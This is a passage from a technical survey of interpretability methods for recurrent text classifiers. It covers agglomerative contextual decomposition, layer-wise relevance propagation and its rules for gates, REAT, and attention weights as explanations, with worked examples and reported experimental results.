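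Arras and colleagues object to the measures used in the table, and their objection is stronger here because averaging over contexts moves the scores toward those that a linear model, or a rater who hasn't seen the sentence, would give. The average describes what "worth" usually does in this network, but someone who wants to know why the network rejected one review may care more about what "worth" did after "not". Arras and colleagues left sampling methods out of their comparison for this reason. The approach can partly address the concern by keeping some context words fixed. With "not" fixed in "not very interesting", both "interesting" and "very interesting" get negative scores, because removing either makes the phrase less negative.

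### Building a tree of phrases

Contextual decomposition can score any phrase, but a sentence can contain too many phrases for a reader to examine. A sentence of 20 words has 210 runs of adjacent words, and one of 40 words has 820. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) proposed agglomerative contextual decomposition, which searches these phrases and arranges the important ones in a tree.

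The procedure starts by scoring every word separately and putting the words in a queue, highest score first. It then repeats two steps:

1. Take the highest-scoring group from the queue, along with any others that come close to it, and add them to the tree.
2. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word on either side. Put each extended group in the queue, ranked by how much its score exceeds that of the group it came from.

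The search stops once it has selected all the words. For "not very good", the tree shows "very" and "good" combining into a strongly positive phrase, which "not" then turns negative. The search works with any method that can score a group of words, not only contextual decomposition. Jin and colleagues combined it with their sampling scores on a network that identifies relations between people. The search picked out "a sister" followed by a person's name as the evidence for a sibling relation.

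Singh and colleagues used a tree to diagnose why their LSTM had classified a negative review as positive. The tree showed that the LSTM had scored both main parts correctly, "a great ensemble cast" as positive and the claim that the cast can't "lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score went wrong only where the two parts joined, which suggests that the network had learned a false interaction between them. Word scores would have shown a mix of positive and negative words and left the cause unclear.

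They also changed the scoring rules to make the method work on other kinds of network, for example by dividing each bias between the two parts in proportion to their size. When Jin and colleagues tried these rules on their treebank LSTM, the correlations were 0.25 for words and 0.19 for phrases, far below those of the original rules. This is a problem with the modified scores, and the search can use better ones.

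HEDGE, which *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) presents alongside the agglomerative method, instead builds its tree from the top down, starting with the whole text and dividing it according to the interactions it detects. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this procedure does not have to be derived separately for each type of network.

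Singh and colleagues tested their trees on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class. The students saw explanations from two LSTMs and had to say which LSTM was more accurate. One was a copy of the other with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which reduced its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each question included one review that only the first network had classified correctly and one that only the second had, so the students could not tell from the predictions which network was more accurate. On the treebank, the students did better than chance only with the trees and with plain contextual decomposition. The trees did significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion but not significantly better than plain contextual decomposition, so the evidence supports the phrase scores more than their arrangement in a tree.

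In a second task, the students ranked the explanations by how much each made them trust the network. They ranked the trees significantly higher than every other method, including plain contextual decomposition. But every prediction in that task was correct and came from the better network, so the task measured how convincing the students found the explanations and didn't test whether the trees would help them notice a bad prediction.

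## Relevance propagation and additive decomposition: tracing the output back through the gates

Contextual decomposition follows one phrase at a time forward through the network, with a new pass for each phrase. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the logit. It divides the logit among the numbers that produced it, then divides each share in turn until the shares reach the words, so one backward pass scores every word in the sentence. REAT, a simpler method that Du and colleagues published in 2019, calculates what the network added to its state at each word and how much of that remained at the end.

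Unlike the word scores from contextual decomposition, those from both of these methods add up to the logit, or come close.

### Passing relevance backward

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 for networks that classify images. Arras, Montavon and colleagues extended it to LSTMs and GRUs in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017). Relevance is the share of the logit that LRP assigns to a number in the network. LRP starts by setting the relevance of the output for the class being explained to its logit, and the relevance of all other outputs to zero.

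Much of an LSTM consists of weighted sums, and these are easy to divide. If a value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ has relevance $R_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

This is the epsilon rule. The outer sum adds up the relevance that $z_i$ receives from every value it helped to produce. Suppose a value of 0.5 is made up of 0.6 from one input, −0.2 from another and 0.1 from the bias, and its relevance is 1. With a negligible $\epsilon$, their shares of that relevance are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.2.

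The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. If the contributions are 5.0 and −4.9, they nearly cancel, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 50 and −49. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 halves both shares but also loses half of the relevance. Arras and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.001 for sentiment analysis.

The bias also takes a share, which goes no further because a bias has no inputs. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* therefore defines a decomposition with a separate term for it:

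$$z_c = R_{\text{bias}} + \sum_t R_t$$

Arras and colleagues also tried spreading the bias's share evenly over the inputs. This restores the total, but it attributes to the words a constant that doesn't depend on them.

An activation such as $\tanh$ passes its relevance on unchanged, and the epsilon rule then divides it among the terms of its input. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) compares this to asking how much of Alice's income, $t(px + qy)$, comes from each of her two positions. The positions get credit in the ratio of $px$ to $qy$, whatever $t$ does to the total. In the earlier example of $\tanh(1 + (-0.5))$, which is 0.462, contextual decomposition gave the two terms 0.843 and −0.381, while LRP gives them 0.924 and −0.462.

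One backward step through an LSTM then looks like this, if the gates receive no relevance:

1. The relevance of the hidden state $h_t$ goes to the cell state $c_t$.
2. The relevance of $c_t$ splits between the new content $i_t \odot g_t$ and the old content $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, in proportion to their values.
3. The new content's share goes to the candidate $g_t$. The epsilon rule divides it among the current word, the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the bias.
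4. The old content's share goes to $c_{t-1}$, which also receives the relevance of $h_{t-1}$.

The procedure then repeats one word earlier. A word's score is the total relevance of its embedding's coordinates.

### Dividing a product

The assumption that gates receive no relevance needs defending, because there is no obvious way to divide a product between its factors. Setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero, whereas removing one term from a sum leaves the others in place.

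Researchers have used four conventions, which Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare. Here is what each does with a gate of 0.9, a signal (the number that the gate multiplies) of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.45:

| Rule | To the gate | To the signal |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | 0.45 |
| Proportional | 0.289 | 0.161 |
| Proportional to absolute values | 0.289 | 0.161 |
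| Half each | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The first rule, signal-take-all, comes from the 2017 paper on sentiment. Ding and colleagues proposed the proportional rule for machine translation in the same year. The half-and-half rule comes from *RUDDER* (2018), which uses LRP to divide a delayed reward among the actions that led to it. All four rules conserve relevance, so that property can't be used to choose between them.

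The proportional rule treats the product of gate and signal as if it were a sum. A gate of 1 leaves a signal of 0.5 unchanged, yet the rule gives the gate two thirds of the relevance. Negative signals can also make the rule unstable. With a gate of 0.9, a signal of −0.5 and a relevance of −0.45 to share, the gate receives −1.01 and the signal 0.56. If the signal is −0.9, the denominator is zero. Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilizing constant from 0.001 to 0.2 to keep the rule numerically stable. Using absolute values avoids the instability but still gives an open gate most of the relevance.

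### The case for giving everything to the signal

The 2017 paper justifies signal-take-all by arguing that the gate has already had its effect by the time LRP reaches it. If the signal is 0.5, a gate of 0.9 lets through 0.45 and a gate of 0.1 lets through 0.05. The larger product makes up more of the cell state, so it receives more relevance at the previous stage of the backward pass. On this view, gates control how much information passes and are not information themselves.

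The 2019 chapter adds a mathematical argument from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework for deriving LRP rules. It models the relevance of the product as a function of the two inputs to the activations, with a constant $k$ for everything further up the network:

$$R(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)\,k$$

The next step is to find a nearby point where this function is zero and expand around it. Since $\sigma$ is never zero, the signal's input $z_s$ has to be. The nearest such point leaves the gate's input unchanged, and the first-order terms there are

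$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = \sigma(z_g)\, z_s\, k$$

The gate therefore receives no relevance. The signal's term is only approximate, because $\tanh$ flattens as its input moves away from zero. With $k = 1$, a gate of 0.9 and a signal of $\tanh(0.549) = 0.5$, the term is 0.494, whereas the product of the gate and the signal is 0.45. The term is exact if the signal has no $\tanh$.

Put more plainly, the rule treats the gate as a constant. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) describes gates as weights that differ from step to step. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* treats $i_t \odot \tanh(\cdot)$ as a single activation function, so that ordinary LRP applies. This makes the rule easy to use, but the network computes its gates from the words, so a word that affects the prediction only by opening or closing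 a gate gets no credit.

The rule works well on ordinary LSTMs. It did far better than the other three in arithmetic and word-deletion tests. Its sentiment heat maps also look sensible. In the 2017 experiments, the words with the highest relevance for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", while the plain gradient gave high scores to "broken-down" and "lackadaisical".

The relevance of a negation depended on the word that followed it. When the class being explained was "very negative", "n't" had positive relevance before "funny", because it helped make the sentence negative, and negative relevance before "waste". In their 2019 evaluation, Arras and colleagues averaged the scores over short phrases that the LSTM had classified as expected. For 213 phrases like "not good", with "negative" as the class being explained, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the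 positive word −1.4. For 347 phrases like "very good", with "very positive" as the class, the intensifier averaged 1.1 and the positive word 4.5.

These patterns fit how people read the phrases, which is evidence of plausibility. They also show a limit of LRP, which has no separate score for the interaction between "not" and "good", so any joint effect is mixed into the two words' individual scores.

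*XNAP* (Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues, 2020) also applies signal-take-all beyond text, to an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process. In one example, the network predicts that a lender will decline an application, and the analyst can infer from the high relevance of an earlier "Add details" step that important details are missing.

### When a gate carries information

The 2019 chapter describes a case where the rule fails. An agent moves left and right along a line and can pick up a money bag and coins. Only coins collected after the money bag earn a reward, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM to predict the reward from the sequence of events, then used LRP to find which events it relied on.

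The signal-take-all rule gave relevance to the coins and none to the money bag. The bag mattered only through the input gate. The LSTM had stored the fact that the agent had the bag and used it to open the gate, which allowed later coins to count. The proportional and half-and-half rules both gave relevance to the bag and to the moves that led to it, although a small amount got stuck at the first step's input gate.

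A word such as "not" could act in the same way, by closing a gate on the word that follows. Whether it does depends on what the network has learned, so the best rule for products can differ between networks. Arras and colleagues found a hint of this in ordinary LSTMs too, where signal-take-all did worse on arithmetic when the network had more memory cells, perhaps because the gates had started to store the numbers.

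More recent evidence from transformers is also mixed. These networks multiply vectors by attention weights, which raises the same question. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared LRP with the attention weights held constant against AttnLRP, which splits the relevance of each product in half and uses a further rule for the softmax. They explained the models' choices between singular and plural verbs and recorded how highly each method ranked the verb's subject, on a scale where 1 means always first. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP scored 0.81 and the constant-weight version 0.53. On GPT2-small the order reversed, with 0.63 for AttnLRP and 0.71 for the other. They could not explain the difference. (For the multiplicative gate in Mamba, *MambaLRP* (2024) uses half and half.)

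### Changing the LSTM to suit the explanation

Another response is to change the network so that there is less to argue about. One motive for this is that relevance fades as it passes back through the forget gates. In a simplified LSTM whose candidate depends only on the current word, the relevance that reaches the content added at step $j$ is, for a single coordinate,

$$f_T f_{T-1} \cdots f_{j+1}\; i_j\, g_j\, k$$

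with $k$ the same for every step. Apart from $k$, this is the term that cell decomposition assigns to word $j$. With every forget gate at 0.9, content from 20 steps before the end keeps only 12% of its original size. As an explanation of that network, the fading is correct, because the network did forget. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know which early action earned a late reward.

The 2019 chapter therefore proposes a different LSTM:

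$$g_t = a\,\sigma(W_g x_t + b_g)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad o_t = \sigma(V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = a'\, o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are small constants. Without a forget gate, early content keeps its full weight. The candidate now uses $\sigma$ instead of $\tanh$, so everything that enters the cell is positive, and a large positive contribution can no longer cancel a large negative one. The current word enters only through the candidate, and the gates depend only on the previous hidden state, so relevance has a single route to each word. Since the cell state can now only grow, the design uses negative biases in the candidate and the input gate to keep it from drifting upward.

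The output gate can still keep a contribution out of the output until a later input opens the gate. A second version removes the output gate, and a third removes the input gate as well. The money-bag experiment used the second version. Its candidate is always positive, like a gate, so the Taylor argument for signal-take-all no longer applies. It therefore makes sense that the other rules did better there.

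Arras and colleagues expect the simpler networks to solve many of the same problems, perhaps with more memory cells. But changing the architecture requires training a new network, and explaining the new network provides little information about the old one.

Researchers now use LRP on larger systems with recurrent parts. A temporal graph network, for example, stores a state for each account in a social network and updates it, often with a GRU, whenever that account interacts with another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking*, point out that earlier explanation methods held these states fixed and so missed the events that had shaped them. Their method passes relevance back through the GRU updates. On two of their datasets, tracing further back at first improved the selection of important events, but then worsened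 it because there were more events to choose from.

In *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) address the missing interactions by adding up the relevance of all paths through the network that include a given event, or several events together. They can then score a whole chain of infections in a simulated epidemic, as well as each contact in it.

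### REAT: new evidence and later forgetting

REAT stands for "recurrent attribution". It applies to any network whose state changes according to

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde{h}_t$$

The vector $\alpha_t$ is the retention, the proportion of each coordinate of the old state that the network keeps. The remaining term, $\tilde{h}_t$, is the new evidence from step $t$. A GRU fits this form exactly, with the update gate $u_t$ as its retention and $(1 - u_t) \odot g_t$ as its new evidence.

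To score a word, REAT finds the new evidence by subtraction, reduces it by the retention at every later step, and multiplies by the class weights:

$$S(x_t) = W_c\Big[\alpha_T \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot (h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1})\Big]$$

For example, a GRU with a single state coordinate and an output weight of 1 might read three words and have states of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 after them in turn. Its retention is 0.5 at the second word and 0.8 at the third. The first word adds 0.6, and a fraction 0.5 × 0.8 of that remains at the end, for a score of 0.24. At the second word, the network keeps 0.3 from the old state, so the new evidence is 0.4. A fraction 0.8 of that remains, for a score of 0.32. At the third word, the network keeps 0.56 and ends at 0.5, so the new evidence is −0.06.

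The naive method scores each word by the change in the state at its step, which gives 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. The first word gets by far the largest score, even though the network has forgotten more than half of what that word contributed.

REAT is closely related to LRP. When LRP with signal-take-all passes the final 0.5 back through the same GRU, it first gives 0.56 to the old state and −0.06 to the third candidate. The 0.56 then splits into 0.24 and 0.32 for the first two candidates, so all three scores match REAT's. REAT stops at the candidates, while LRP goes on to divide each candidate's relevance between the current word and the previous state.

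That last division can change the words' scores a great deal. Suppose the second candidate, 0.8, is $\tanh(1.1)$, with 0.3 of the 1.1 coming from the second word and 0.8 from the old state. REAT assigns all of the 0.32 to the second word. LRP assigns it 0.09 and passes the other 0.23 back to the first word, whose score rises from 0.24 to 0.47.

The "new evidence" that the network adds at a step already depends on earlier words, through both the candidate and the gates. In "not worth", REAT attributes to "worth" everything the network added when it read that word, including any effect of "not". Cell decomposition has the same problem. LRP with signal-take-all corrects it for influence that passes through the candidate, but not for influence that passes through the gates.

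Du and colleagues also use REAT to score phrases. For the words from $q$ to $r$, the formula is

$$S(x_{q:r}) = W_c\Big[\alpha_T \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_{r+1} \odot \big(h_r - \alpha_r \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_q \odot h_{q-1}\big)\Big]$$

In the example, the last two words together get a score of 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.26, which is also the sum of their separate scores, 0.32 and −0.06. Every phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, because the intermediate states cancel. The interaction between two phrases, as contextual decomposition measures it, is therefore always zero. Du and colleagues show a heat map in which "does" counts slightly against a negative prediction and "does n't serve up" counts strongly for it. That change comes from adding in the scores of the other words, so it isn't evidence that REAT has isolated the effect of the negation.

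For a bidirectional GRU, REAT scores each word once in each direction and adds the results.

### Why the scores always add up

REAT's three scores sum to 0.5, the final state, and so do the naive ones. In fact, any retention values at all would give the same total:

| Retention at words 2 and 3 | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 (the network's own) | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.06 | 0.5 |
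| 1 and 1 (no forgetting) | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 0 (total forgetting) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 (made up) | 0.018 | 0.192 | 0.29 | 0.5 |

To see why, write $A_t$ for the product of all retention values after step $t$. Then $\alpha_t \odot A_t = A_{t-1}$, and the part of the score inside the brackets becomes

$$(h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot A_t = A_t \odot h_t - A_{t-1} \odot h_{t-1}$$

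When we add these terms, each one cancels part of the next, leaving only $A_T \odot h_T - A_0 \odot h_0$. The product $A_T$ has no factors, so it equals 1, and the initial state $h_0$ is zero, so the sum is $h_T$. This holds for any retention values, even ones taken from a different network or a random number generator.

Completeness therefore can't show that REAT is faithful. The case for REAT on a GRU depends on its retention values, because the update gate sets how much of the old state the network keeps.

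### The approximation for LSTMs

An LSTM does not fit REAT's form so neatly. Its cell state does, with the forget gate as the retention, but the classifier uses the hidden state, $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. Du and colleagues bridge the gap by approximating $c_t$ as $h_t / o_t$, which leads to the retention

$$\alpha_t = \frac{f_t \odot o_t}{o_{t-1}}$$

This can be greater than 1, although REAT's general rule assumes values between 0 and 1. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an output gate that goes from 0.1 to 0.8, it is 7.2. That turns out to be harmless, because the intermediate output gates cancel in the full formula:

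$$S(x_t) = W_c\Big[o_T \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k \odot \big(\tanh(c_t) - f_t \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

The more serious part of the approximation is that the method replaces $c_t$ with $h_t / o_t$, which is exactly $\tanh(c_t)$. The two are close only when the cell state is small. A cell state of 0.2 becomes 0.197, but one of 3 becomes 0.995.

Suppose the cell state is 3 before the last word, where the forget gate is 0.5 and no new content is added. The cell state falls to 1.5 and, with the output gates at 1, the hidden state falls from 0.995 to 0.905. REAT counts half of 0.995 as carried over from the earlier words and attributes the rest of the new hidden state, about 0.41, to the last word. The last word therefore gets a large positive score, even though it added nothing to the cell and slightly lowered the hidden state.

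The older cell decomposition of Murdoch and Szlam applies the forget gates inside the $\tanh$ and gives that word a score of zero. REAT has the advantage of also working on GRUs, but cell decomposition tracks forgetting more accurately on an LSTM with large cell states. Here too, checking the total does not reveal the error, because REAT's scores still add up exactly to the logit.

### Ranking positive words above negative ones

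Du and colleagues tested REAT's word scores on reviews that contain both a positive and a negative adjective from published word lists, such as "It is ridiculous, of course but it is also refreshing". A method passes on a review if its scores for the positive class rank the positive word above the negative one. They found 78 such texts in the Stanford treebank (SST) and 99 in their Yelp data, and tested three networks on each. The table gives the percentage of texts on which each method passed.

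| Reviews and network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Naive state changes | REAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, GRU | 41.0 | 44.9 | 84.6 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| SST, LSTM | 42.3 | 52.6 | 80.8 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| SST, two-way GRU | 26.9 | 42.3 | 85.9 | 92.3 | 88.5 |
| Yelp, GRU | 57.6 | 58.6 | 84.8 | 55.6 | 87.9 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 44.4 | 42.4 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Yelp, two-way GRU | 38.4 | 33.3 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 92.9 |

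REAT has the best result in four rows and ties for the best in a fifth. The naive method beats it on the two-way GRU for the treebank. (LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, scored between 73.1% and 80.8%.)

Most of the leads are small. On the treebank GRU, the lead over gradient times input is one text, with 67 texts (85.9%) against 66 (84.6%). The clearest result is on the Yelp GRU, where accounting for forgetting raises the score from 55.6% to 87.9%. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because of the baseline of zeros, since its results have varied a lot with the baseline elsewhere.

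The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it assumes that the network treats "refreshing" as positive and "ridiculous" as negative. If the network treats either word differently, a faithful method should fail the test.

Du and colleagues found such a misreading in their LSTM, which classified a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence. REAT attributed the largest share of that prediction to "terribly". They suspected that the network treated the word as a form of "terrible". When they replaced it with "extremely", the network classified the review as positive with 81% confidence, and with "very" the confidence was more than 99%. When they changed "extremely effective" to "terribly effective" in another review, the prediction went from 99.7% positive to 99.0% negative.

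## Attention weights as explanation: the case for reading them

Relevance propagation and REAT both depend on rules that researchers chose, and a different rule can give the same word a different score. Many recurrent networks, however, already compute an attention weight for each position in the text and use these weights to average their hidden states when making a prediction. Anyone who wants an explanation can read the weights without choosing a rule.

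### The attention layer

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier networks encoded the whole source sentence as one vector before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. The new network kept the hidden state of every source word and computed a new weighted average of those states for each word of the translation. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

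A text classifier needs only one such average. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the usual design. A bidirectional LSTM produces a state $h_t$ at each position by joining the forward network's state at that word to the backward network's. The attention layer gives each state a score $e_t$, in one of two common ways:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q) \quad \text{(additive)} \qquad\qquad e_t = \frac{h_t^\top q}{\sqrt{m}} \quad \text{(scaled dot-product)}$$

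Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned, and $m$ is the number of coordinates in a state. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output layer multiplies the weighted average by the class weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad z_c = W_c \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

In question answering, the query vector $q$ encodes the question. A classifier that reads a single text has no question to encode, so its designers either make the query a learned constant or omit it. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, interpret this case as a general question about which vectors contain the most important information.

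For example, scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 for three states give weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. The weights are always positive and sum to 1.

### Why the weights look like an explanation

The best argument for reading the weights is that the network used them to compute the prediction, whereas a heat map from integrated gradients comes from a separate procedure that may misdescribe the network. The network multiplied $h_t$ by $\alpha_t$, so if $\alpha_t$ is 0.001, almost nothing of $h_t$ reached the output layer directly, regardless of any convention about mixed terms. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, attribute the popularity of attention as an explanation to this explicit weighting.

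The weights are also not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, stress that the parameters behind them learn together with the rest of the network, so each part depends on how the others work. The effect of training is easy to see in a two-class network with a single logit $z = W\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where a positive $z$ means a positive review. The derivative of the logit with respect to one score is

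$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\,(W h_t - z)$$

On a positive review, training adjusts the model to increase $z$, so it raises the scores of states more positive than the weighted average and lowers the rest. On a negative review, it does the reverse. Over many reviews, states that strongly favor one class should gain weight and neutral ones should lose it.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, worked this out for a simple network that applies attention directly to word embeddings, assuming a balanced dataset in which every word is clearly positive, negative or neutral. With a suitable scaling factor (the $\sqrt{m}$ above), words tied to either class should get higher scores than neutral words. With an unsuitable one, positive and negative words can get scores of opposite signs, and one class's words then get most of the weight wherever they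 occur. Training therefore gives a reason to expect sensible weights only under some settings.

Attention weights are also convenient, because they are available as soon as the network has made its prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, concede this but consider it a minor advantage, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

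A display of attention weights is also easy for almost anyone to understand. When Bahdanau and colleagues' network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights for "zone" peaked at "Area", and those for the next two words moved backward through the English phrase. In a negative movie review that Jain and Wallace show, the word "waste" stands out. The appeal of such a picture is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

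Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim for attention is a modest one. They hold that the weights provide an explanation, not the only possible one. Other weights might have led to the same prediction, but these are the ones the network computed. (Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith tested whether the weights identify the inputs that mattered, and started a long dispute.)

### A network built to be read

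In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed a network around its attention weights. They wanted it to predict illness from health records as accurately as a recurrent network, while letting a doctor see which visits and entries led to the prediction, as the coefficients of a logistic regression would. They thought an ordinary attention layer would not be enough, because it weights the states of a recurrent network, which are hard to interpret.

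Their solution was to move the recurrence into the weights. Each visit $j$ is a vector $x_j$ with a 1 for every diagnosis, medication or procedure code on record, and the network embeds it by a plain matrix multiplication:

$$v_j = W_{emb}\, x_j$$

Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest, much as a doctor might go through a file. The first produces one weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The second produces a vector $\beta_j$, with values between −1 and 1, that weights the coordinates of the embedding. The prediction depends on their combined sum:

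$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc + b)$$

Since the embedding is linear, the sum separates into one term for each code $k$ at each visit $j$:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

These contributions are signed and, with the bias $b$, sum exactly to the logit. Choi and colleagues point out that $\alpha_j$ alone shows which visit was influential "but not why". So even in a network designed to be interpretable, the explanation is the whole product rather than the attention weight alone.

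RETAIN was tested on predicting heart failure, using 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. The measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a random patient who developed heart failure a higher risk than a random patient who did not.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.790 |
| Recurrent network with ordinary attention | 0.862 |
| Recurrent network | 0.871 |
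| RETAIN | 0.871 |

So the readable design lost almost no accuracy here. The evidence that it helps doctors is much weaker, because it comes from one patient's record. In that record, old skin problems contributed little and recent heart problems contributed a lot to a predicted risk of 24.7%. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%, whereas a model that only counts codes would have predicted the same risk for both orders.

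Adding two heart medications to the record lowered the predicted risk to 21.7%. The medications had negative contributions, but the contributions of the heart diagnoses at the last visit also shrank. The codes for those diagnoses had not changed, so the medications must have altered the weights on them. The formula for $\omega_{j,k}$ treats the weights as fixed, so this part of the medications' effect shows up only when someone runs the model with and without the medications and compares the results. Relevance propagation has the same limitation when it gives a gate no relevance.

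### What a weight leaves out

Unlike RETAIN's contributions, ordinary attention weights have no sign. A large weight on "horrible" and a large weight on "wonderful" look the same on a heat map, whichever class the network predicts. The weights also sum to 1, so a word can get more weight in one review than in another just because the words around it scored lower.

The output layer can supply the missing sign. Moving $W_c$ inside the sum gives

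$$z_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(W_c h_t)$$

Sun and Lu call the quantity in brackets a polarity score. Suppose that the three states with weights 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12 have polarity scores of 0.1, −2 and 1. Their contributions to the logit are then 0.05, −0.70 and 0.12, and sum to −0.53. The position with the largest weight has the smallest effect on the logit. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes an extreme case for a small transformer, in which the output layer maps a position's vector to zero and its attention weight, however large, has no influence on the prediction.

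Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the missing sign misleads. They took the word with the highest weight, removed or masked it, and checked whether the network became less confident, as it should if the word had supported the prediction. On Yelp the confidence rose instead in 31% of cases, and on news articles in 28%. When they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the figures fell to 2% and 3%. (For the logit, that gradient is $W_c h_t$, so the product is the term in the sum above.)

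Liu and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the missing sign. But when they multiplied the weights by the absolute value of the gradient, which has no sign either, the figures still fell to 15% and 7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from ranking a different word first. This suggests that raw weights are often a poor measure of the size of a word's effect, in addition to omitting its direction.

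Attention weights also leave out interactions between words, and the output layer can't restore them. Attention computes one weight for each position and none for pairs of positions. If the network puts most of its weight on "worth" in "not worth the time", the map highlights "worth". It doesn't show whether "not" made the state at "worth" negative, or played any role at all. Contextual decomposition can at least put a number on that interaction.

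### Weighting a state is not weighting a word

The sum over positions resembles the word-by-word account that decomposition methods produce, since it has signed terms and is complete apart from any output bias, but its terms belong to hidden states rather than to individual words. In a bidirectional LSTM, the two halves of $h_t$ together process every word, so each state can contain information from the whole text. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, describe the weight as pertaining to the word in context.

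How much this matters depends on how far information spreads. Bahdanau and colleagues expected each state to focus on the words nearby. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used gradients to measure how much each word influenced each state and how evenly that influence was spread, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For bidirectional LSTMs with ordinary attention, the average was 0.71 on long movie reviews and 0.93 on the Stanford treebank. In a 19-word sentence, about average for the treebank, 0.93 corresponds to about 15 equally influential words. Gradients are an imperfect measure, but these averages are far from the value expected if each state reflected only one word.

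Relevance propagation could divide each term $\alpha_t (W_c h_t)$ further by passing it back through the LSTM. This would give each word a score, but the score would depend on the same rules for gates and activations that reading the weights was supposed to avoid.

The alternative is to change the network so that its states stay closer to their words. Tutek and Šnajder try several ways of doing this. The simplest joins each word's embedding to its state, so that the attention layer averages both. Another adds a penalty during training for the distance between the two:

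$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert_2^2$$

The constant $\delta$ sets how strict the penalty is. A third design trains the network both to classify and to guess masked words from its states, which encourages the states to keep information about individual words. RETAIN goes further than any of these because the vectors it averages are computed without recurrence. All of these designs require training a new network, so they can't be used to explain one already in use.

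### Hard and sparse attention

Defenders of attention also suggest making the network choose between positions. Softmax gives every position some weight, so the reader has to decide which ones are important. Hard attention instead selects one position at a time and ignores the others. This selection has no useful gradient, however, so training needs reinforcement learning or other complicated techniques, as Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) explain in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. As a compromise, they propose local attention, which predicts a position and computes a weighted average within a small window around it.

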